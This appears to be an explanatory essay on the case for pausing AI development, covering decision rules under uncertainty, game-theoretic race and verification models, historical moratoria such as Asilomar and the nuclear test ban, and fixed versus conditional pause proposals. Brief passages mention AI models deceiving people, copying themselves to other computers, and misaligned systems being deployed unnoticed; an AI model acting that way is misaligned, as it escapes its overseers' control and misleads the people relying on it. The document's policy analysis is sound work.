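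Switching to a decision rule that compares only worst cases doesn't necessarily settle whether to pause. *From Cluelessness to Clarity*, an entry in a 2026 essay competition on DiGiovanni's argument, applies such a rule to pausing and continuing. Without a pause, companies may deploy a misaligned system before anyone notices the problem. With a pause, reckless developers may still build such a system, and the capabilities that others have held back may then arrive all at once. The essay finds the two outcomes equally bad, so the rule can't choose between them. Asking which is more likely would require the kind of probability judgment that the rule was meant to avoid.

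Many critics reply that people have to choose something, and that a best guess is better than none. DiGiovanni answers that having to choose doesn't create an impartial reason for either option. Forecasters have a good record on questions such as elections and wars, but they have never been able to check their guesses about an action's total consequences across the whole future. Others assume that the unknown effects cancel out. DiGiovanni replies that each newly discovered consequence is evidence about those still undiscovered, and that there is no reason to expect the evidence to balance exactly.

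A stronger objection is that the argument seems to undermine everyday decisions too, because people also make those with incomplete knowledge. DiGiovanni answers that everyday choices involve familiar mechanisms and a record of success, whereas attempts to improve the distant future have a history of discoveries that made good plans look harmful. *The Train to Arbitraryland* accepts some of this but objects that nobody has said where trustworthy guesses end and hopeless ones begin. It gives the extreme case of a button that is certain to cause an overall catastrophe, which an impartial person would clearly have a reason not to press. This shows that the argument's conclusion can't hold in every imaginable situation, though a pause is a much less clear-cut case.

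The competition attracted 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). Elliott Thornley won by arguing that people can reject some options even under DiGiovanni's kind of uncertainty. Suppose a badly designed pause yields 60 if the technology is safe and 20 if it is dangerous. Neither full speed nor the ban is better than this pause in both states. But a lottery with a 40 percent chance of full speed and a 60 percent chance of the ban yields 64 and 24 on average, so it beats the bad pause at every probability of danger. People can use this argument to rule out poor options, but not to choose between full speed and the original short pause, since each is best at some probability.

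Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, would replace the all-or-nothing rule with degrees of preference. One of Vinding's formulas divides the gap between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. If the chance of danger is between 10 and 50 percent, full speed has a midpoint of 70 and a half-width of 20, and the short pause has a midpoint of 68.5 and a half-width of 11. The score is 1.5/31, or about 0.05, a very slight preference for full speed. The short pause is preferred to the ban with a score of 2.6. This matches common sense better than calling both comparisons either settled or impossible to decide, but people still have to agree on the ranges. The judges, who included DiGiovanni, found promise in the winning essays but didn't significantly change their minds, and they withheld a larger prize of up to $50,000.

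DiGiovanni accepts that the argument applies only to impartial altruism and similarly far-reaching values, and leaves in place reasons such as honesty and compassion. This limit may be the most important reply to the argument when choosing between pausing and continuing. Someone who cares about the people now alive can still compare their chances of dying from disease with their chances of dying in an AI catastrophe, however poor the estimates are. The argument weakens the case for a century's delay much more, because that case depends on the value of the distant future.

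Some people argue that unawareness favors stopping AI. Stopping changes the world less than building superintelligence does, so its effects should be easier to predict, and it gives people time to discover what they have missed. DiGiovanni rejects the general strategy of leaving hard questions to better-informed successors, because trying to help them also has unpredictable long-run effects. A pause may have such effects over the whole future of the universe, but over a few years, people know far more about a world with today's AI than about one with superintelligence.

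## When rivals can keep going

A country that pauses AI development loses ground to any rival that continues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that governments may face a trade-off between advancing their own AI and adopting safety measures that slow it down, particularly if they think other countries aren't adopting similar measures. Each country's best choice then depends on what it expects the others to do.

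### A two-country game

Suppose two countries each choose whether to pause or race. If either races, there is a chance q of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. The table shows one country's expected payoff, using made-up numbers.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 60 | 0 |
| Race | 100 × (1 − q) | 50 × (1 − q) |

At q = 0.2, a country that races gets 80 if its rival pauses and 40 if its rival races, while a country that pauses gets 60 if its rival also pauses and 0 if its rival races. Racing is better whatever the rival does, so both countries race and get 40 each, although they would have got 60 each if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

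At q = 0.5, racing alone yields only 50, so a country that expects its rival to pause does better by pausing too and getting 60. This makes a mutual pause stable. A mutual race is also stable, because a country that expects its rival to race gets 25 by racing and nothing by pausing. The threshold for a stable mutual pause is q = 0.4, where racing alone and a mutual pause are worth the same, since 100 × (1 − 0.4) = 60.

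Above that point, each country's choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to keep the pause. If that probability is p, pausing is worth 60p and racing is worth 100 × (1 − q) × p + 50 × (1 − q) × (1 − p). Pausing is better when p is above 5 × (1 − q)/(1 + 5q).

| Risk of catastrophe (q) | Confidence needed that the rival will pause |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 71% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 33% |
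| 0.9 | 9% |

Both countries have to believe the risk is that high. If one thinks q is 0.2, it will race no matter what the other does.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute the usual view among supporters of racing that the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people, is a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that the benefits of racing may be smaller than its supporters think, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. If winning alone were worth 80 instead of 100, a mutual pause would become stable at q = 0.25.

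*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that a worse catastrophe deters nobody. In its model, a catastrophe hits every player no matter who causes it, so the risk cancels out when each player decides when to launch. Similarly, racing is better at every q below 1 in the right-hand column of the payoff table. The risk deters a country only if holding back makes its rival more likely to hold back too.

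### Why competitors take more risks

Racing countries or companies can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

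Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is. A team that cuts its safety slightly, by ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × enmity more than letting a rival win. The cut also adds a risk of disaster of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at:

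s = µ/(enmity × n)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The paper's formulas for three levels of information give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
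| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. A higher µ makes it safer, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a competitor is close behind, has a reason to take risks. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging teams.

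*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, spreading the same total resources over more firms shifts resources from safety to speed and makes a catastrophe more likely. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. The model also implies that a firm that can credibly commit to going more slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too.

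Some experimental evidence suggests that rivalry itself encourages risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it added to a player's own risk, which was capped at 10, 60 or 90 percent. The experimenters conclude that early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind encouraged unsafe choices, as did players' attitudes to risk. But each player risked only their own payoff, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when one player's gamble could ruin both.

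### A front-runner and a laggard

In Armstrong and his co-authors' model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this restriction in a game between two countries, a front-runner and a laggard. Each country either pauses to make its AI completely safe, or races and accepts a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins.

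Depending on the inputs, the stable outcome may be a mutual pause, a mutual race, either of the two, or a pause by the front-runner while the laggard races. The laggard is usually harder to restrain, since it is likely to lose if both pause. It keeps a mutual pause if:

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1

C is the harm from losing control of superintelligence, relative to the benefit of winning safely. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 if the loser shares fully in the benefits to 1 if the winner takes everything. P is the front-runner's chance of winning if both countries make the same choice, and σ is technological uncertainty.

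For a small lead of 0.1 on the model's scale and a σ of 0.1, P is 73 percent. If the winner takes everything, C must be at least 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.731 − 1, or 2.79, so a catastrophe has to be nearly three times as bad as a safe win is good. The table shows how a smaller prize or more uncertainty changes this threshold.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Mutual pause is stable from C = | Mutual pause is the only stable outcome from C = |
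|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.79 | 4.31 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.65 | 2.71 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.19 | 1.39 |

A smaller prize reduces the temptation to break the pause. Uncertainty helps because it reduces the advantage a country gains in the race by cutting corners. Moderate uncertainty also narrows the range of C in which the countries need to trust each other, from 2.79–4.31 to 1.19–1.39.

A large lead makes the front-runner more willing to pause but does little to stop the laggard from racing. At a lead of 0.3, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the front-runner would pause whatever its rival did, even if C were zero. The laggard would keep racing unless C were at least 3.93.

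A real moratorium might achieve much less than the model suggests, because the model assumes that if both countries pause, one of them still wins and its superintelligence is certain to be safe. Roussel and his co-authors also describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always builds it. So σ measures how hard it is to predict the winner, and the formulas don't show how governments would act if they thought nobody could win.

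The paper argues that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, and cites open letters, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. These are good evidence of concern, but they don't show that any government would put C at 2.79 or even 1.19.

### Restraint that a rival can see

In these games, each side chooses once, but real competitors can watch each other and respond. According to Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

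In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether two firms could slow down without any agreement. Each firm can change its speed at any time, up to a maximum of 1, while safety methods improve at a fixed speed g. Both firms face a shared hazard once the more advanced firm gets ahead of those methods. Each firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's capability rises.

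With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a constant hazard, the results are:

- Below a hazard of 0.5, the firms can't sustain a safe pace. Racing together makes each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g) × (α − β) = 0.5, which is more than the danger costs them.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both firms would do better at a safe pace, but a race is also stable. A firm that expects its rival to race gains (1 − g) × α = 1 by keeping up.
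- Above 1, the safe pace remains stable and an all-out race doesn't.

This resembles the two-country game, except that a high enough risk rules out the race. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a lasting lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh therefore think outside evaluators who track unreleased models could help.

That seems to contradict the finding that information makes races more dangerous. The teams in the 2013 model learn who is ahead but can't respond to each other's choices, whereas these firms can reward a rival's restraint by holding back too.

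*Racing to Ruin* shows that a race can still last longer when firms notice sooner that a rival has stopped. In this model, stopping is permanent, and each firm fears that its rival will never stop. In one example, a firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop, but the danger is so great that stopping may still be worthwhile. If a firm takes more than 2.3 periods on average to notice that its rival has stopped, both may stop at once. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, and the race continues until disaster. If it takes even less time, stopping first is worthwhile because a willing rival will soon follow.

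### How long a leader can pause alone

*Agreements Have a Clock* applies Gan's takeoff model to two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning knowledge it picks up from the leader. Diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. If the leader halts, diffusion fades as the gap closes, so the follower takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. The leader can therefore pause alone for at most 12 months without being overtaken. The 81 percent is not a measurement, because Gan chose the diffusion rate to match the AI Futures Project's estimates of the gap and the catch-up time.

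A domestic rule that looks safe for one country can be dangerous when a rival is racing. The percentages below give the chance that either country's AI causes a catastrophe during the takeoff.

| What the leader does while the follower races | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Race at full speed | 80% |
| Cap its own monthly risk | 97% |
| Use only older models for AI research | 87% |
| Give 5% of computing power to capability research and 25% to safety | 41% |
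| Pause for 12 months and do safety research | 29% |

The risk cap and the lag on research models delay the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous. The follower then nearly catches up, and the world faces two highly dangerous programmes at once.

The leader can gain time by protecting its research. Halving diffusion would lengthen the follower's catch-up time by 2.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for controls on chips, would add 1.3 months.

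### Why growing computing power shortens the response time

If both countries pause, neither loses ground. But in Gan's model their computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a country secretly resumes development, the faster it closes a given gap.

| Months into the pause when the follower cheats | Time it needs to catch the paused leader |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months |
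| 24 | 5.7 months |

The leader has to discover the breach and restart its own programme within that time. Inspectors who take ten months to find a breach would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

Monitoring also has to be good enough that a country gains nothing by cheating. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause, 3.2 from a secret advance that goes unanswered and 1.0 from an open race. If inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability p, the expected payoff from cheating is 1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p). This is no higher than the 2.5 from a mutual pause if p is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

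Inspectors can therefore miss most breaches and still deter them. But they have to find breaches faster as the pause goes on. An average detection time of 31 months is enough at the start, but by month 24 it has to fall to 15 months.

Faster monitoring costs more, and neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing. At Gan's assumed cost, both countries would agree to pay for enough monitoring only until month 18.9. Halving the cost moves that date to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If the countries also commit to equal safety research, the date moves to month 25.5 at the original cost. Gan made up the payoffs, so these dates aren't forecasts of how long a treaty would last.

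A government might want more protection than deterrence provides, because a country that cheated despite a 32 percent chance of detection in time would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring. This would cost each country about 5.2, while each gains only 1.5 from the agreement.

More evenly matched rivals have even less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. The two couldn't start an agreement if monitoring cost as much as assumed, but they could if it cost half as much.

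The threat to restart must also be believable. In Gan's example, an open race carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe. When he instead uses the 80 percent risk from his takeoff model, the leader would at first rather let a cheating rival get ahead than race. Safety research makes the threat believable after 6.1 months, but the agreement then works only until month 10.4. A very high risk can therefore weaken a pause by making retaliation too dangerous, an effect that the simple two-country game leaves out.

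### What a completed mutual pause does to risk

The next table again shows the chance of a catastrophe from either country's AI during the takeoff. The figures apply if nobody cheats and safety research continues throughout the pause.

| Course | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 87% |
| The leader pauses alone for about 12 months | 29% | 49% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 26% |
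| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | 10.3% |

The follower's participation in a 12-month pause lowers the risk only from 29 to 27 percent. The main advantage of a mutual pause is that it can last longer.

These low figures depend on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere once one country completes the takeoff, for example because it uses its AI to defend the world. If the other country's programme stays dangerous until it completes the takeoff too, a 24-month mutual pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 79 percent. The figures also depend on Gan's fitted estimate of how well safety research works.

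### Whether inspectors could verify a pause

Muhammad Amir, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, objects that a freeze fails as soon as one side suspects the other of cheating. He argues that nobody can inspect an AI model the way they inspect a reactor, because AI depends on data, algorithms, computing power and talent from around the world. He points out that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was producing advanced chips within a year of the US tightening controls meant to prevent this.

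The two-country game supports Amir when the perceived risk is only slightly above 0.4, since almost any suspicion of cheating then makes racing the better choice. At a risk of 0.5, however, a country should keep pausing unless it thinks the chance of cheating is above 29 percent, and at 0.7 that threshold rises to 67 percent. Verification can therefore leave some doubt, as long as it keeps the perceived chance of cheating below the threshold.

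Inspectors may be able to verify a pause without understanding the models. Under the AI Futures Project's plan for a verified pause, which Gan uses as his main example, each country would declare its computing power. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies could train models only in audited facilities. A large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity, which should be harder to hide than an algorithm.

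Nobody has yet shown that such a system would catch a determined government in time. Gan leaves open whether inspections would work technically. Counting declared chips won't reveal a secret stockpile, so inspectors would probably have to monitor chip factories and sales too. Better algorithms could also reduce the number of chips a hidden programme needs.

Gan's model also assumes that every reported breach is real and that both countries learn of it. A false alarm could restart the race even if both sides had kept the agreement. The model counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes, but Gan cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. A government might therefore refuse inspections it could easily afford because it fears what inspectors would learn about its data centres.

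## How earlier moratoria began, held and ended

In the models, the analyst chooses how long a pause lasts, who obeys it and how fast safety knowledge grows in the meantime. Four real cases give some evidence about these assumptions: a halt to gene-splicing experiments in 1974, a US funding pause on virus research in 2014, the nuclear test moratorium of 1958, and recent calls not to build "mirror" bacteria.

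These four cases were hand-picked, so they can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the 1974 moratorium, which makes its effect hard to judge. Each case also involved fewer developers and smaller profits than AI does.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to splice bacterial genes into SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. A colleague warned him that the virus's tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 other researchers had an easy way to join DNA from different species. No accident had happened, but scientists at a conference that June asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards.

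The Academy's committee, chaired by Berg, replied in July 1974 with a public letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). The committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment but left the rest of molecular biology free to continue. The first type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The second would attach DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

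The halt was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. The letter also called for an international meeting early in 1975. Nobody could enforce the halt, but Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, report that everyone complied. Both helped organise the meeting, so they aren't neutral, although the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives the same account. Scientists had little to gain from breaking the moratorium in secret, because they get credit for discoveries by publishing them.

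About 150 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that on the last morning an overwhelming majority voted to resume work with safeguards. Only four or five people, including James Watson and Stanley Cohen, opposed the final statement. Both had signed the letter calling for the moratorium seven months earlier, but Watson now wanted to end the moratorium without the detailed restrictions.

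The scientists had learned little about the danger. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) admitted that they knew little about how well laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab. The molecular biologists who spliced genes didn't usually do the kind of research needed to find out. Fredrickson adds that some answers could come only from the experiments people were worried about.

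The conference found a way to proceed without those answers. Researchers would use bacteria and viruses too weak to live outside the laboratory, and would match their precautions to four levels of risk. These precautions ranged from little more than lab coats and a ban on eating at the lowest level to air locks and showers at the highest. A few experiments remained off limits, including those with toxin genes.

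The next day, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of this research, adopted the statement as interim rules. The NIH issued full guidelines in July 1976 and could withhold money from anyone who ignored them. In 1977 scientists concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ, and at the end of 1978 the NIH relaxed the rules. By 1995, according to Berg and Singer, researchers had done millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health.

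The moratorium allowed time to agree on rules, and most of the knowledge came later, from research done under those rules. The rules started strict and loosened as evidence came in, much like Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit.

### Gain-of-function research, 2014–17

Gain-of-function research gives a germ new abilities, such as spreading more easily. In 2011 scientists revealed they had made a deadly bird flu that could pass between ferrets. Virologists agreed to stop such work for 60 days in early 2012, but the halt lasted more than a year, according to WNYC's *NIH Lifts Ban On Research That Could Make Deadly Viruses Even Worse* (2017).

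After accidents with anthrax and bird flu at US government laboratories in 2014, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding that October for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible through the air. It could enforce the pause only through its own funding. It stopped work under contracts but relied on researchers with existing grants to pause voluntarily, according to the questions and answers it published in November (U.S. Government, 2014). The pause initially affected 18 projects, 7 of which later received exemptions (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

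The exact scope of the pause was unclear. KPBS (2014) reported that it affected efforts to develop a small animal in which to study MERS, although doctors badly needed treatments for the disease. An NIH committee decided that the pause did not cover coronavirus experiments in Wuhan, China. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, describes the dispute that followed. Some of the hybrid viruses in those experiments turned out to be more harmful to mice with human genes, and critics argue that the pause should have covered them.

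The pause was to end when the government adopted a new policy. The government hoped to do this in less than a year, but it took 38 months. Its advisers commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits and finished their recommendations in June 2016. Officials then took another 18 months to turn these into a policy, though the original plan had allowed three months for this.

The new policy set eight criteria for funding, including that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch objects in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* that researchers could always meet this criterion by asking a question that only a dangerous experiment can answer, such as whether one particular strain could evolve to spread between ferrets.

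Two of the paused projects passed the new review in 2018 and ended in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022). The GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the health department doesn't always publish key information about these reviews, so it is hard to tell whether they made research safer.

The restrictions later returned in a stricter form. *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (Kuiken, 2025) describes how the NIH began to suspend and terminate funding after an executive order in 2025. In July 2026, a new policy barred federal funding for seven kinds of research. Forty projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. About half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

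### Nuclear tests, 1958–61

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test dropped radioactive fallout on the Marshall Islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, and public alarm about testing grew. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc experts agreed that a network of about 170 land stations could detect most violations of a test ban. President Eisenhower then offered to stop American tests for a year from 31 October, when treaty talks would begin, if the Soviet Union did the same. Britain joined the moratorium.

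At first, the announcement led to more testing. The United States carried out 37 tests in the seven weeks before the deadline, and the Soviet Union kept testing until 3 November. The models leave out this kind of rush. An AI pause announced in advance could similarly prompt companies to hurry their largest training runs.

For almost 34 months afterward, none of the three countries set off a nuclear explosion that it counted as a test. American scientists secretly ran dozens of experiments with almost no nuclear yield, which their government didn't count as tests. Weapons production never stopped, and the American stockpile roughly tripled, to more than 20,000 warheads. The moratorium reduced fallout and held back new designs, but it left the state hazard of nuclear war in place.

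Nothing enforced the nuclear test moratorium except each side's threat to resume. The governments meant it to lead to a treaty but never agreed on what should happen if the talks dragged on. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to test again, though he promised to give notice. The Soviet government promised not to test unless the West did. France had made no promise, and it tested its first bomb in February 1960.

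On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and did so two days later. It had prepared in secret, and it carried out 59 tests by the end of the year, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks but didn't test in the atmosphere until April 1962. Nuclear powers carried out 178 tests that year, more than in any other year.

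People mainly learned how hard it is to detect underground tests. New American data suggested that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought, and physicists calculated that setting off a bomb in a large cavity could muffle the blast. Largely for this reason, the 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, but allowed underground tests.

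### Mirror bacteria, since 2024

Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but natural organisms build their proteins and DNA from only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism, and so might the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. It could then spread widely and kill people, animals and plants. The scientists relied on argument alone, because nobody had built a mirror bacterium, and they thought doing so would take at least a decade.

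They asked researchers not to try to make mirror cells, and funders not to pay for attempts, unless strong evidence emerged that mirror life wouldn't be so dangerous. They didn't object to making individual mirror-image molecules, which could be useful as drugs. Some of them had hoped to build mirror cells themselves but gave up the idea.

The 2026 US policy also bars federal funding for research on mirror life. No government had banned the research by law when Huxiu's article appeared that September, and scientists disagree about whether to ban it. Compliance is easy so far because nobody could build a mirror organism soon, but it will be harder if a laboratory gets close.

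### What helped the pauses to hold

| | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function | Nuclear tests | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to hold back | Molecular biologists in many countries | 18 US-funded projects at first | Three governments | A few laboratories |
| What they gave up | Seven months of promising research | Research of disputed value | Better weapons | Little so far |
| How easily others could detect a breach | Hard before publication | Easy for the funder, hard elsewhere | Easy in the atmosphere, hard for small underground tests | Hard before publication or release |
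| Condition for ending | Better evaluation or containment | A new federal policy | A treaty, with no agreed fallback | Strong evidence of safety |
| Length | 7 months | 38 months | 34 months | Continuing |
| What people learned | How to contain experiments, but little about the hazard | How to review projects, but little about whether reviews work | The limits of detection | Too early to say |

Having few participants didn't guarantee that a moratorium would hold. The test moratorium involved only three governments and ended in a burst of testing, while the gene-splicing moratorium held across many laboratories. This is probably because a government that waited might fall behind an enemy, whereas a biologist who waited might lose a few months' lead on a colleague.

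The biologists' pause in 1974 also cost no industry any sales because, according to Berg and Singer, useful products from gene splicing began to multiply only in the mid-1980s. AI companies already have customers, investors and expensive data centres, so the comparison with 1974 makes an AI pause look easier than it would be.

Good detection didn't save the test moratorium either, because the Soviet Union decided to leave it openly. Monitoring can deter secret cheating, but it can't stop a government that has come to prefer an open race. It can still give a rival more warning of the preparations.

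None of the three completed pauses produced safety knowledge automatically. In 1974, the people who had stopped work could not measure the hazard themselves. A pause intended to produce knowledge needs its own research programme, funded and suitably staffed from the first day.

### Exit conditions

The government overran its schedule in 2014–17 partly because the pause could end only when the government itself adopted a new policy. Researchers could do nothing to speed up that policy, and officials faced few consequences for delay. A similar overrun could ruin a pause by a country with a 12-month lead over its rivals.

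A fixed end date would keep a pause from running too long, but it would also end the pause even if the danger had not decreased. The 1974 letter combined a condition with a date for a meeting. The scientists at Asilomar had to decide whether to continue the moratorium, and they could also end it in stages, allowing the safer experiments first.

It also matters whether anyone can meet the condition while the pause lasts. If only the forbidden experiments can show that a technology is safe, a pause that waits for proof of safety will never end. The 1974 letter avoided this problem by allowing work to resume once either containment improved or the hazards were better understood. The condition for mirror bacteria is more demanding, because researchers have to gather the evidence from mirror-image molecules and ordinary bacteria instead of mirror bacteria themselves. That may be reasonable when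 the possible harm is so great and the organism itself has so little benefit.

### How pauses can backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways an AI pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Apart from overhang, several have some support in these cases.

Bostrom fears that badly designed regulation could slow useful work without reducing the real danger. The suspended tuberculosis projects may be an example. He also fears that a pause could prolong exposure to dangers that the halted research would have reduced, as the interruption to the MERS work might have done. A third concern is that an international agreement would tempt some parties to cheat. The Soviet Union came close to this when it prepared for its tests in secret, although it carried them out openly.

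There is less evidence that a pause drives research elsewhere. During the gain-of-function pause, WNYC reported that some scientists wondered whether laboratories abroad would take over the work. But the pause also applied to the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier, because his experiments depended on NIH money. The Wuhan experiments continued because of how the NIH interpreted its own definition, not because work had moved abroad to escape a ban. France's bomb shows that countries outside a moratorium may carry on, but France began work on it before the moratorium.

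Biology offers little support for Bostrom's worry that a premature pause will make people less willing to accept another. The dangers that scientists feared in 1974 never appeared, yet virologists agreed to stop work in 2012 and other biologists called for restraint on mirror bacteria in 2024. Berg and Singer even think early caution helped scientists avoid restrictive laws. Still, these were mostly different people facing different dangers, and biologists' patience may not be a good guide to that of voters or investors.

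The record on whether pauses become permanent is mixed. Three pauses have ended, but two of them lasted much longer than planned. Bostrom expects a pause to be less likely to become permanent if it comes from practical policymaking rather than from a political movement against the technology. The two rounds of US restrictions on virus research loosely fit this expectation. Officials and scientific advisers designed the 2014 pause, and it ended. The 2025 order came after years of political argument over the origins of COVID-19, and it led to a lasting ban on federal funding. But the pandemic itself may explain the difference.

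These cases can't be used to test Bostrom's fear that a national security exemption would push AI from civilian companies into the military. The gain-of-function pause allowed exceptions for national security or public health, but the seven exemptions don't show whether any work moved to military laboratories. Nuclear testing doesn't help either, because it was military from the start.

The earlier moratoria also provide no evidence on whether enforcing a pause would create a dangerously powerful state. The biologists relied on reputation and research grants, and the nuclear powers relied on the threat to resume. None of them had to inspect private companies worldwide or stop a profitable industry from growing, so they didn't need the kind of control apparatus Bostrom has in mind.

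## How proposals for advanced AI use these frameworks

Most people who want to slow AI down don't start from a formal model. Their proposals still have to specify the same things a model requires: which option to choose, when it starts and ends, who judges, and what must be true for the choice to be right. Proposers often leave that last assumption unstated.

### From a fixed pause to a conditional one

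In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause, which AI laboratories did not adopt. Its signatories wanted the laboratories to stop at once and write shared safety rules in the meantime, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The signatories thought a pause was already due, so they named no warning sign that would start it. They also set no test of whether six months had been enough.

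Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any serious degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In terms of Gan's model, he believes safety productivity was close to zero in 2023 and is high now. That is a reasonable view of research on models, but it leaves out the letter's other purpose, which was to allow time for building rules and institutions. That work takes years whatever the models can do.

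Some critics of the letter preferred a conditional pause. Regulators would test each new model for dangerous abilities, such as copying itself to other computers without help. A developer whose model did well on most of the steps would have to stop improving it until there was good evidence that the danger was under control. Supporters give several reasons for waiting until then:

- Safety researchers get more powerful models to study.
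- The public becomes more willing to pause as evidence builds up, so the pause may last longer.
- Nobody has to give up anything they are already doing.
- People who disagree about AI in general can agree not to build a system that tests show to be very dangerous.

A conditional pause is harder to explain than a simple one, and companies have more opportunities to game it. It can also start too late, because governments need years to negotiate a treaty. Supporters can address the delay by setting the trigger low, but a low enough trigger makes the pause immediate.

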